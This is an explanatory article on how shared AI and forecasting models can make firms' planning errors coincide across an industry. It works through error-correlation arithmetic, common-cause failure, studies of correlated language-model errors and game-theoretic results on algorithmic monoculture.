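# Shared planning models and correlated errors across an industry

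## What a shared planner is and what correlated error means

A shared planner is one forecasting or planning model whose output sets many firms' decisions, such as how much stock to order, how many lorries to book or how large a plant to build. It may be a conventional forecasting program or a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current software agents. When firms plan separately, some build too much and others too little, so a good part of the error cancels across the industry. Firms that share a planner tend to have correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong at the same time and in the same direction, and much less of the error cancels.

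Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defines monoculture as a single algorithm making all the decisions in a domain, and polyculture as different algorithms making different decisions. The paper also warns against condemning monoculture because of the crop analogy alone. The warning is fair, because a mistaken forecast need not spread the way a plant disease does. The concern about shared planners rests on the arithmetic of averages and does not depend on the analogy.

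### Three arrangements

Firms can come to share a planner in three ways, and the risks differ.

In the most centralised arrangement, one planner has authority over all the firms, as a ministry or a parent company might. There is one forecast and therefore one error. The advantage is that the planner sets the total, so it can respond to a shortage of 100 units by ordering 100 units and dividing them among the firms.

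In a looser arrangement, many firms each run the same model, with nobody in charge of the whole. Each copy plans for its own firm without information about what the other copies order, so twenty copies may each try to fill the same gap. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market of this kind, in which fifty shippers used language models to choose a haulage company. They point out that such agents share a prior, meaning the assumptions a model starts with before it receives any local data, and do not need to observe one another to act alike. In herding, by contrast, firms act alike by watching and copying one another, which takes time, while copies of one model can make the same choice on the first day.

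*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, describes the errors of a model that many institutions use as perfectly correlated. This is the extreme case, because two firms that feed the same model different sales records will get different plans. Language models can also give inconsistent decisions on repeated runs of the same prompt, as Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. This scatter differs from firm to firm and largely averages out, but error from the model's own assumptions does not.

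In the third arrangement, which is the hardest to notice, the firms use different models that share data or methods. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on American banks, defines algorithmic coupling as correlation between firms' AI-driven decisions that comes from shared model architectures, training data or vendors. In its formula, the correlation between two banks' decisions equals a baseline that would exist without AI, plus a term that appears only if both banks have adopted AI and that grows with the overlap between their vendors. The formula is an assumption about how coupling works, not a measurement. Even without AI, planners' errors were never fully independent, because human planners read the same trade press and official statistics.

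Outside banking, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews a similar idea, the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that harm comes from different users adopting the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other products are built) or models with the same training data. In that literature, the harm is usually that every employer or lender rejects the same person. In industrial planning, the equivalent would be that every supplier underestimates the same demand. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen concluded that a business that buys from several AI providers may still face simultaneous failures, because apparently independent systems often share infrastructure, data and decision-making traits.

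A single firm can do little about this. It knows which software it licenses, but it may not know which foundation model the software runs on, and it has no reason to know what its competitors run. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, argues that firms in a sector can acquire a shared dependency that none of them can see from its own position or remove through its own controls.

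### How far AI planning has spread

No single AI planner directs a whole industry in 2026, and most firms are far from such an arrangement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used a large US Census Bureau survey, found that about 18% of businesses used AI as of April 2026. In the same paper, the share weighted by employment is considerably higher, at 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, because large firms adopt more. Distribution, production and sourcing, where a planner would set orders and output, were among the functions where firms used AI least. However, 45% of the businesses that use AI use it for strategy and business development, which usually includes decisions to build plants. This is weak evidence, because the category could cover anything from a capacity forecast to a slide deck, but it suggests that firms could come to share a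 planner through a general chatbot as well as through planning software.

Large companies are further along. In The Hackett Group's *Supply Chain AI Adoption Becomes Pervasive as Cost and Modernization Pressures Intensify* (May 2026), 74% of enterprises said that they had implemented or piloted AI in sales and operations planning, the process by which a company matches its output to expected sales. The figure for advanced planning and scheduling was 72%. Both figures combine pilots with deployments. The release separates them for inventory optimisation, where 15% of organisations had implemented AI and 68% were piloting it. Hackett is also a consultancy that sells AI projects. Similarly, in a survey of 500 supply-chain professionals for the standards body GS1 US, 41% said that their organisations could test new technology but struggled to extend it across operations, according to EconoTimes'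 *GS1 US Survey Finds 41% Struggle to Scale Supply-Chain Technology* (2026).

Even fewer companies let software act on its own plans. Gibson (2026), in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, reports that the research firm Gartner expects only 5% of organisations with some automation in supply-chain planning to make even a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030. Of the 243 senior leaders Gartner surveyed, all at organisations with revenue of at least $500 million, 83% said their organisation had spent $3 million or more on automating planning, so money is not the obstacle. Gartner expects software to take over routine matters such as replenishment first, while people keep strategic ones such as supply network design. Long and colleagues likewise describe most uses of language models in supply chains as narrow, with one model on one task. Gieger and Metzger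 (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that most supply chains still depend on people to carry decisions between disconnected systems. Freight may automate sooner, as Ezaki and colleagues report that the first commercial agents that automate carrier sourcing were announced in 2026.

Autonomy is a poor measure of the problem. A manager who approves every order by hand still passes on the forecast's error if she has no better forecast to compare it with. Gartner (2025) predicted that 70% of large organisations will use AI-based demand forecasting by 2030, and for correlated error this figure matters more than the 5%. It doesn't show how many different models will produce those forecasts. The best official count comes from finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest outside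 suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The European Central Bank has since warned that the same AI technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that utilities, toolmakers and chip manufacturers will buy their planning from as few suppliers, which is an inference from finance.

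### A buildout with five stages

A buildout is a large expansion of industrial capacity across several dependent stages. The hypothetical buildout in this section has five: power supply, materials, equipment, chip plants and data centres. Each stage has 20 firms of equal size, 100 in all, and each firm must decide now how much capacity to have ready in a few years.

Suppose one stage will need 100 units of capacity, so each of its firms should build five. Each firm's plan has a standard error of 20%, or one unit. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the plans will fall between four and six units, and about one in twenty will miss by more than two units. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

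The firms in the next stage mostly care about the total. If one equipment maker builds four units and another builds six, the chip plants still get the ten they need. Because the firms are equal in size, the percentage error in a stage's total is the average of its firms' percentage errors. The typical size of that average depends on the error correlation, r.

For two firms, r is the covariance of their errors divided by the product of their standard errors. It is 0 when one firm's error doesn't help predict the other's. The firms here have equal standard errors, so r is 1 when they always miss by the same amount in the same direction, leaving aside any constant bias, which comes up below. For a whole group, r is the average over all pairs of firms. When r is positive, each firm's error can be pictured as the sum of a common part, which is the same for every firm, and a part of its own. Then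 r is the share of the error's variance (the square of its standard error) that comes from the common part.

Correlation between models' errors is separate from the models' accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes earlier work on the "Rashomon effect", in which many equally accurate models for the same task give conflicting predictions about individual cases, as happens for many tasks. The mistakes of twenty such models would partly cancel, while those of twenty copies of any one of them would cancel far less, even though each model would have the same standard error in both cases.

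### The variance of the average error

With N firms, each with standard error s, the variance of their average error is

s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances, each equal to s², and N(N − 1) covariances (counting each pair in both orders), which average rs². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average, which is the expression above.

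The term s²(1 − r)/N comes from the firms' own errors. It shrinks as firms join, because some miss high while others miss low. The other term, s²r, comes from the common error. It does not contain N, so this part of the average error, called the error floor, stays the same however many firms join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for populations of AI trading agents. In its tests of current models, the floor was about half of a single model's variance.

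The table applies the formula to one stage of the buildout, where 20 firms each have a standard error of 20%. It gives the floor as a standard error, s√r, so that readers can compare it with the other standard errors. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

| Error correlation r | Standard error of the average | Error floor | Effective number of planners | Chance that the stage falls short by 20% or more |
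|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0% | 20 | about 4 in a million |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 6.3% | 6.9 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 11.6% | 11.0% | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 18.0% | 17.9% | 1.2 | 13% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1 | 16% |

When the stage needs 100 units, it typically ends up with 95 to 105 if errors are independent and 80 to 120 if they are perfectly correlated. The second range is no better than one firm planning alone would achieve. Adding firms helps very little once r is substantial. At r = 0.3, going from 20 firms to 200 lowers the average error from 11.6% to 11.0%.

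A firm cannot tell from its own past forecasts which row of the table it is in, because its plans have a standard error of 20% in every row. To find out, somebody has to compare errors across firms.

The effective number of independent planners, in the fourth column, puts the loss in another way. It answers the question of how many fully independent planners, each with the same standard error s, would produce the same average error as the N correlated ones. Independent planners numbering M would have an average with variance s²/M. Setting that equal to the formula and solving for M gives

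M = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

At r = 0.3, twenty firms are equivalent to about three independent planners, and at r = 0.8 to about 1.2. Suppose ten firms use one model and ten use another, firms with the same model make identical errors, and the two models err independently. The average correlation over all pairs of firms is then 0.47, and the effective number of planners is exactly two, as it should be with two independent models.

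Most of the loss of independent planners happens at low values of r. A correlation of 0.05 already makes twenty planners equivalent to about ten independent ones. Human planners' errors are correlated even without AI, so the top row of the table, where r is 0, poorly represents an industry before AI. If the baseline correlation were 0.3 and a shared planner raised it to 0.8, the error in the stage's total would grow from 11.6% to 18%, a much smaller increase than the one from 4.5% to 20% between the table's extremes. Both correlations are illustrative, and the actual value of r for capacity plans in a real industry is not known, with or without AI.

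### Random error and constant bias

The formula covers random error, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low and averages zero in the long run. A planner can also have a constant bias. Suppose customers place the same order with two suppliers to be sure of delivery, and the suppliers' software counts both orders as real demand. Every supplier's plan will then be too high every time, say by 10%.

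Averaging across firms does not remove this bias. If b is the bias, the mean squared error of the average is b² plus the variance given above. With a bias of 10%, a standard error of 20% and independent random errors, the typical error of the average is 11% for 20 firms and about 10% for a thousand. Adding more firms cannot bring it below 10%.

On a single occasion, a bias and a common random error look alike, because either one makes all the firms wrong in the same direction. Over repeated occasions, a common random error changes direction unpredictably, so nobody can correct for it in advance. A bias stays in the same direction, so a firm that has seen its forecasts run 10% high for several rounds can lower the next one accordingly. This correction requires several comparable rounds, which a buildout without close precedent may not provide.

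Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each planner's average error before comparing what remains. Two models that both run 10% high can therefore show a correlation of zero if their remaining errors are unrelated. Ross and colleagues likewise measure the correlation of a component that is defined to have an average of zero. A low measured correlation suggests that the models' random errors are mostly unrelated, but the models may still share a bias.

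### Common-cause failure

Firms also protect themselves with backups, where even a weak correlation does far more harm than it does to averages. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate parts fail from one cause. The usual example is two power supplies plugged into the same socket. The second is there in case the first fails, but a fault in the socket stops both.

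Suppose a chip plant has three backup suppliers for a critical gas, and each fails to deliver 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's failures have a common cause that stops all three, such as an overly low demand forecast they all bought from the same vendor. This common cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The chance of three independent failures is still below one in a million, so it adds almost nothing. The three suppliers are therefore about a thousand times more likely to fail together than the plant's managers would calculate from the suppliers' individual records.

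A fourth supplier with the same forecast would not help. It would cut the chance of independent failure by another factor of about a hundred, but the one-in-a-thousand chance of joint failure from the shared forecast would stay the same, just as adding firms does not lower the error floor. The correlation between any two suppliers' failures in this example is only about 0.1. In the table above, a correlation of 0.1 raised the average error from 4.5% to 7.6%, which an industry might tolerate. Here it raises the chance of joint failure from one in a million to one in a thousand.

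The same thing happens when a stage of the buildout relies on its firms to cover for one another, so that a customer whose supplier has built too little can turn to another with spare capacity. This arrangement fails completely only if all 20 firms build too little at once. If each firm is as likely to miss low as high, and their errors are independent, the chance of that is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. The chance rises to one in 21 at r = 0.5, if the errors follow a bell curve, and to one in two at r = 1.

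## How far current AI models make the same mistakes

A firm that shares a planner with its competitors can buy another tool built on a different company's model, but this restores independence only if the new model makes different mistakes from the old one. Researchers have tested this by giving many language models the same questions and comparing their errors. They agree that the errors overlap but disagree about how much of the overlap comes from faults the models share and how much comes from some questions being hard for everyone.

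### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, the newest from 2024, using their answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. Two good models agree whenever both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

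Models from different companies agreed on their mistakes only slightly less often than models from the same company. Other things being equal, the gap was about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture raised agreement by about 8 points on the Hugging Face data.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models converge as they improve, and Ross and colleagues' work on trading agents also links capability with correlation. But the test could partly explain the pattern. A weak model picks wrong options almost at random, while a strong one fails mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong option. Two strong models would then choose the same option even if they were otherwise unrelated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge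 that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth.

A majority vote among models does not correct mistakes that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

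### Forecasts of real events

Planners have to predict outcomes that nobody knows yet, unlike the answers to exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The three models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 when he left out the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably met in training. By the formula for the effective number of planners, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

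This measure overstates what the models have in common. If two people who have never met forecast the same series of coin tosses, and both always answer close to 50%, each has an error of about −0.5 on heads and +0.5 on tails. Their errors have a correlation near 1 because they are forecasting the same tosses, even though 50% is the correct forecast and neither person holds a mistaken belief.

Any forecaster's error on a yes-or-no question has two parts. One is misjudgement, the gap between the forecast and the best probability that the available information supports. The other is the outcome's own randomness, the gap between that best probability and the 0 or 1 that follows. The randomness is the same for everyone who forecasts the question. If M is the variance of each forecaster's misjudgement and V the variance of the randomness, and if the misjudgements are unrelated to one another and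 to the randomness, two forecasters' errors still have a correlation of

V/(V + M)

Spiro does not separate the effect of randomness from that of shared misjudgements, but his figures allow a rough estimate. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, was between 0.16 and 0.18 for the models and 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd. The crowd also made misjudgements, so randomness could contribute roughly 0.084 at most. The variance of a typical model's error, leaving out its constant bias, was about 0.16, so three models with unrelated misjudgements could still show a correlation of about 0.5. The observed correlation was 0.77, which implies that the misjudgements themselves have a correlation of about 0.5 if randomness accounts for the full 0.084, and more if it accounts for less. The models therefore seem to share misjudgements, though probably fewer than the 0.77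 suggests.

In a buildout, firms can all build too much because their planning models share a misjudgement or because of a shock that nobody could have foreseen. If an unforeseeable recession halves the demand for chips, twenty firms with twenty unrelated planners will all have built too much, and no choice of software removes that risk. Changing vendor could at most help a firm avoid the shared misjudgement.

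The three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The correlation does not measure this constant bias.

### Shared difficulty and shared error

Critics of the high correlations argue that models often fail together simply because some questions are hard. This shared difficulty is broader than shared error, in which models give the same wrong answer or miss in the same direction.

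Suppose demand for a new type of chip is very hard to predict, and the forecasts of all twenty chip plants are off by 40%. If the plants share only that difficulty, some will forecast too high and others too low, and their total output will be roughly right. If they also share an error, all twenty may build 40% too little. A test that marks each forecast only as right or wrong records twenty failures in both cases.

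*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested answered the same 160 of more than 12,000 real exam questions incorrectly. On some of these questions, the models' wrong answers were spread about as widely as random choices would be, and on others every model chose the same wrong answer.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove the effect of question difficulty. The study, published by the AI publication Future Shock on its own site, used past answers from 395 models to 27,842 questions. Median agreement between models was 0.498, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from their accuracy alone. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. The median correlation that remained was −0.018, close to zero. In a second panel, ten model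 services answered 1,500 new questions, and a small dependence of 0.068 between model families remained after the adjustment (interval 0.039 to 0.093).

Zinner also found that the groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them. A buyer therefore has little reason to expect that adding a second vendor would protect against shared errors, or that staying with the first would add risk. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models in the first panel had enough answers in common to compare, so the panel is less complete than its size would suggest.

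*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applies a similar adjustment to the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used. The correlation almost disappeared on HELM. On Hugging Face it shrank, and what remained was related to the models' origins, such as their developers and families.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the HELM models are independent, because the analyst has to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the shared error that the analysis should reveal. They demonstrated this with 40 models of one type, random forests, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 40 looked almost unrelated when analysed alone. When the researchers added other types of model, which made mistakes about different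 people, a strong correlation appeared among the original 40. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. The same doubt applies to Zinner's −0.018, because the difficulty estimates come from language models, which may share blind spots.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a NeurIPS paper by Gorecki and Hardt (2025), gives a more moderate picture. They tested 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models were measurably similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Changing only the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's answers. The paper places current models between monoculture and "multiplicity", in which many equally accurate models give conflicting answers.

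Kim and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they simulated hiring by 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have left out about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

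Models seldom all fail together, but that is only partly reassuring for a buildout. The firms at a stage have to build the right amount in total, and one firm that builds enough cannot make up for fifteen that build too little. In hiring, by contrast, one model that gives a different answer is enough, because an applicant needs only one employer to say yes.

### Errors in numerical estimates

A capacity plan is a number, so its errors have a direction as well as a size, which avoids much of this dispute. If a quantity is hard to estimate and two models err independently, both may be far off, but whether one overestimates will not depend on whether the other does. Difficulty alone therefore does not make their signed errors correlate.

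*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzes 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The researchers measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high counts as +1 and one ten times too low as −1. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. The correlation between two models' average errors was between 0.60 and 0.69, even after the researchers removed a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also make all the models look wrong together, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed little.

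The results also compare switching vendors with keeping the same one. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. At those correlations, thirty answers from one model carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about as much as 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. Groups of five different models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than groups made of copies of those same models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model on its own. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

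All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. If capacity planners made the same errors, they would tend to build too little in an unusually large buildout. This is speculative because a planner works from a firm's data, while these models had only the question. They were also small open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the strongest commercial models may err less or differently.

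### Why separately built models err together

The most obvious cause is training data. AI companies train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so a mistaken figure or a popular but wrong opinion can reach all of them. An early study, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), found that systems with the same training data produced more similar outcomes. The results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model.

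Companies also tune their models in similar ways, adjusting them after the initial training according to people's ratings of their answers. Spiro suggests that this may leave different companies' models similarly calibrated. He lists similar architecture as another possible cause, but his data cannot separate the three causes.

Models' errors are correlated partly because of common ancestry. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) adjusted for question difficulty and found that the two most correlated of 276 model pairs were siblings, one pair from the Phi family and the other from the Llama family. Using models from different families may still do little to prevent shared mistakes. In one comparison in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors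 from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on how often each model is wrong.

Models can also fail together because of factors outside the models, such as shared infrastructure. According to *AI Resilience* (2026), the University of St.Gallen's announcement of its report with Zurich Insurance Group, failures from shared weaknesses could spread across whole industries. Zurich has a commercial interest in the subject because insurers pay when many clients suffer losses at once, and it also runs an AI lab with the university.

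An outage at a cloud company can stop several vendors' planners at once, but everyone notices it, and it doesn't make existing forecasts less accurate. Shared data can make the forecasts themselves wrong. If five planning tools take their demand figures from the same market report, an error in the report reaches all five plans, however different the models are. It is unclear how strongly this happens with current models. When Zinner gave models the same wrong evidence, joint failures increased modestly in an older panel and showed no clear change in a newer, smaller one. Severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, making joint failure about four times as likely.

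### Human forecasters also err together

Human planners' errors are correlated too, but perhaps much less strongly. Spiro cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, compared with 0.77 for the models. But he did not measure the human correlation on his own 568 questions. The randomness of the outcomes would have affected the errors of any two people who answered those questions, as it did the models' errors, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap.

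People and models may share some of the same biases. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's average errors across five topics correlated at 0.87 with the models' errors. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. Five topics are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with models learning human mistakes from human writing. If so, an AI planner might repeat a mistake that many people already make and remove the variety among those who do not make it.

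Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people, and did not detect an effect. He checked whether Metaculus forecasters moved towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. They did, but their general movement towards the truth explained the shift. The test would have detected an effect of the size he estimated only about 23% of the time, so it could easily have missed a real one. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models he tested, so they have less reason to copy them than a busy purchasing manager might.

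Forecasts of AI progress show that many people can err in the same direction. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts were also too cautious. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

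Forecasters had done better the year before. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other tests, although it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Most of Todd's many misses also stem from one surprise, faster progress in AI, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. But a data-centre buildout faces exactly this kind of surprise, and firms with human planners would probably all have made the same mistake.

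### From test questions to capacity plans

None of these studies tested forecasts of industrial capacity. The correlations from the Fermi problems are the closest available substitute, and they give a rough idea of how much changing vendors might help. In the earlier example of a stage with 20 firms, the standard error of the stage's total is about 19% if all the firms use the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.91. It is about 16% if every firm uses a different model and the correlation is 0.59. That is well above the 11.6% for a correlation of 0.3, the top of the range Spiro cites for people.

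The true correlations could be lower, because firms would give their planners order books, building permits and other local data that the test questions lacked. They could also be higher, because a model relies more on its training when a buildout has no close precedent, and the firms' local data may all reflect the same customers' optimism.

A direct test would give planning models from several vendors the same firms' records, have each model forecast how much capacity the firms will need in three years, and then compare the signed errors. This would take three years. Using past buildouts would be faster, but the models' training data probably includes how those turned out.

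## Why firms choose the same model, and whether the group loses by it

Firms adopt the same planning model mainly because each expects it to improve its decisions. If one model forecasts more accurately than the firms' own staff, each firm gains by switching to it. The firms may still lose as a group, because a shared model also makes their mistakes coincide. Researchers have studied this conflict mostly through theorems and simulations about employers who hire from the same pool of applicants. Nobody has measured it in a buildout, so the applications to sites, suppliers and capacity below are inferences.

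### Two firms and a better ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers that each hire one person. The model also fits two data-centre companies that each need one site with a grid connection, or two chip plants that each need a supplier with enough output for only one customer. Each option has a true value that is the same for both firms but unknown to them. A firm can rank the options with its own staff, or it can buy a shared ranking that is more accurate but identical for every buyer. The firms pick in random order, and each takes the highest option still available on the ranking it uses.

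The theorem needs two conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the first a preference for the first position. Suppose two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about which option is best. The option that one of them puts first must still be worth more, on average, than the option that the same ranking puts second:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second options on one ranking, and σ₁ is the value of the first option on the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this holds exactly when the firm that picks second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's, given equal accuracy. With the copy, the firm can only get the runner-up, whereas the first option on an independent ranking may be a good one that the rival overlooked.

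The second condition is a preference for weaker competition. The firm that picks second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking, because the first firm then leaves better options behind.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both firms adopt it, they get less in total than if both had kept their private rankings.

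The proof starts with a firm whose rival already uses the shared ranking. If the shared ranking is only as accurate as the private one, the firm prefers its private ranking, by the first condition. If the shared ranking is almost perfect, the firm prefers to share. At some accuracy in between, it is indifferent, so it gets as much from sharing as from being the only firm with a private ranking. By the second condition, it would get more if the rival had a private ranking too. The rival is in the same position, so both firms get less when both share than when neither does. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to share, and if the improvement is small enough, both still get less than if neither shared.

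Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer. The loss occurs on average in normal conditions, even without a crisis or an unusual failure of the algorithm, and they point out that it may therefore be hard to notice.

### A case with three sites

Suppose two data-centre companies choose among three sites worth 2, 1 and 0. A ranking's probability is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, so a lower q makes accurate rankings more likely. Statisticians call this rule the Mallows model, and Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that it always satisfies both conditions.

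The six possible rankings have 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 pairs in the wrong order. With private rankings at q = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 2.625. The best site comes first in the rankings with weights 1 and 0.5, so a private ranking puts it first 57.1% of the time (1.5/2.625). It puts the middle site first 28.6% of the time and the worst site first 14.3% of the time. The firm that picks first therefore gets an average of 1.429 (2 × 0.571 + 1 × 0.286). With a shared ranking at q = 0.46, the best site comes first 59.8% of the time, and the first firm gets an average of 1.472.

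The firm that picks second gets 1.054 on average if both firms use private rankings, but 1.000 if both use the shared one. Sharing thus adds 0.043 for the first firm and takes 0.054 from the second. Both firms overlook the best site 11.6% of the time with private rankings and 12.7% of the time with the shared one. The rate rises even though the shared ranking is more accurate, because the second firm no longer ranks the sites independently.

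Each firm is equally likely to pick first or second, so its expected result is the average of its results in the two positions. The table gives these averages for each combination of choices.

| Firm 1's ranking | Firm 2's ranking | Firm 1 gets | Firm 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | 1.241 | 1.241 | 2.483 |
| Shared | Private | 1.277 | 1.229 | 2.505 |
| Shared | Shared | 1.236 | 1.236 | 2.472 |

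Firm 1 does better by using the shared ranking, whatever Firm 2 does. Its payoff rises from 1.241 to 1.277 if Firm 2 uses a private ranking, and from 1.229 to 1.236 if Firm 2 uses the shared one. The same is true for Firm 2, so both firms use the shared ranking, and their combined payoff is 2.472 instead of the 2.483 they would get if both used private rankings.

That loss is under half a percent. The pair would do best if one firm used the shared ranking and the other a private one, but when both share they get only 1.4% less than that. The loss also occurs only in a narrow range, when the shared ranking puts the best site first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one firm would keep its private ranking, and above it, the two firms would get more by both sharing than by both using private rankings.

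Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples show losses of a similar size. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 from the shared ranking and would get 0.552 from private ones. In another case, with three candidates and bell-curve errors, the loss is about 4%. They also show that under the Plackett-Luce model, another common description of noisy rankings, the second firm does as well with a copy of the first firm's ranking as with an independent ranking of the same accuracy. For one type of error and 15 candidates, the copy is better.

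The loss can be much worse if some options have negative value, such as a plant that never earns back its cost. With such options, Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which the best possible total value is positive but the total is negative when firms share a model.

### Markets with many firms

Two firms can form at most two separate opinions of an applicant, so little variety is lost when they share an algorithm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, NeurIPS 2024) studies markets with many firms and fewer places than applicants. Each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. That error is the same at every firm if they share an algorithm, and independent across firms if they use separate ones.

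In this model the market settles on a cutoff score, and an applicant gets a place if at least one firm scores them above it. With separate algorithms, the outcome therefore depends on the applicant's highest score. Peng and Garg proved that, as the number of firms grows, separate algorithms come to select only the best applicants, even though each firm's scores stay just as noisy and the firms share no information. Adding firms doesn't improve selection under a shared algorithm, because one mistakenly low score still excludes a good applicant from every firm. The number of applicants without a place is the same in both cases, since the number of places is fixed.

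The result requires the errors to be "maximum-concentrating", which means that the highest of many independent errors becomes predictable as their number grows. Bell-curve errors meet this condition. If one firm's error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 20 independent errors has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Every applicant's best score then gets roughly the same boost, so the better applicants still rank higher. If errors instead follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, the highest of 20 has a standard deviation of about 1.3, and the highest score is no more reliable than a single one.

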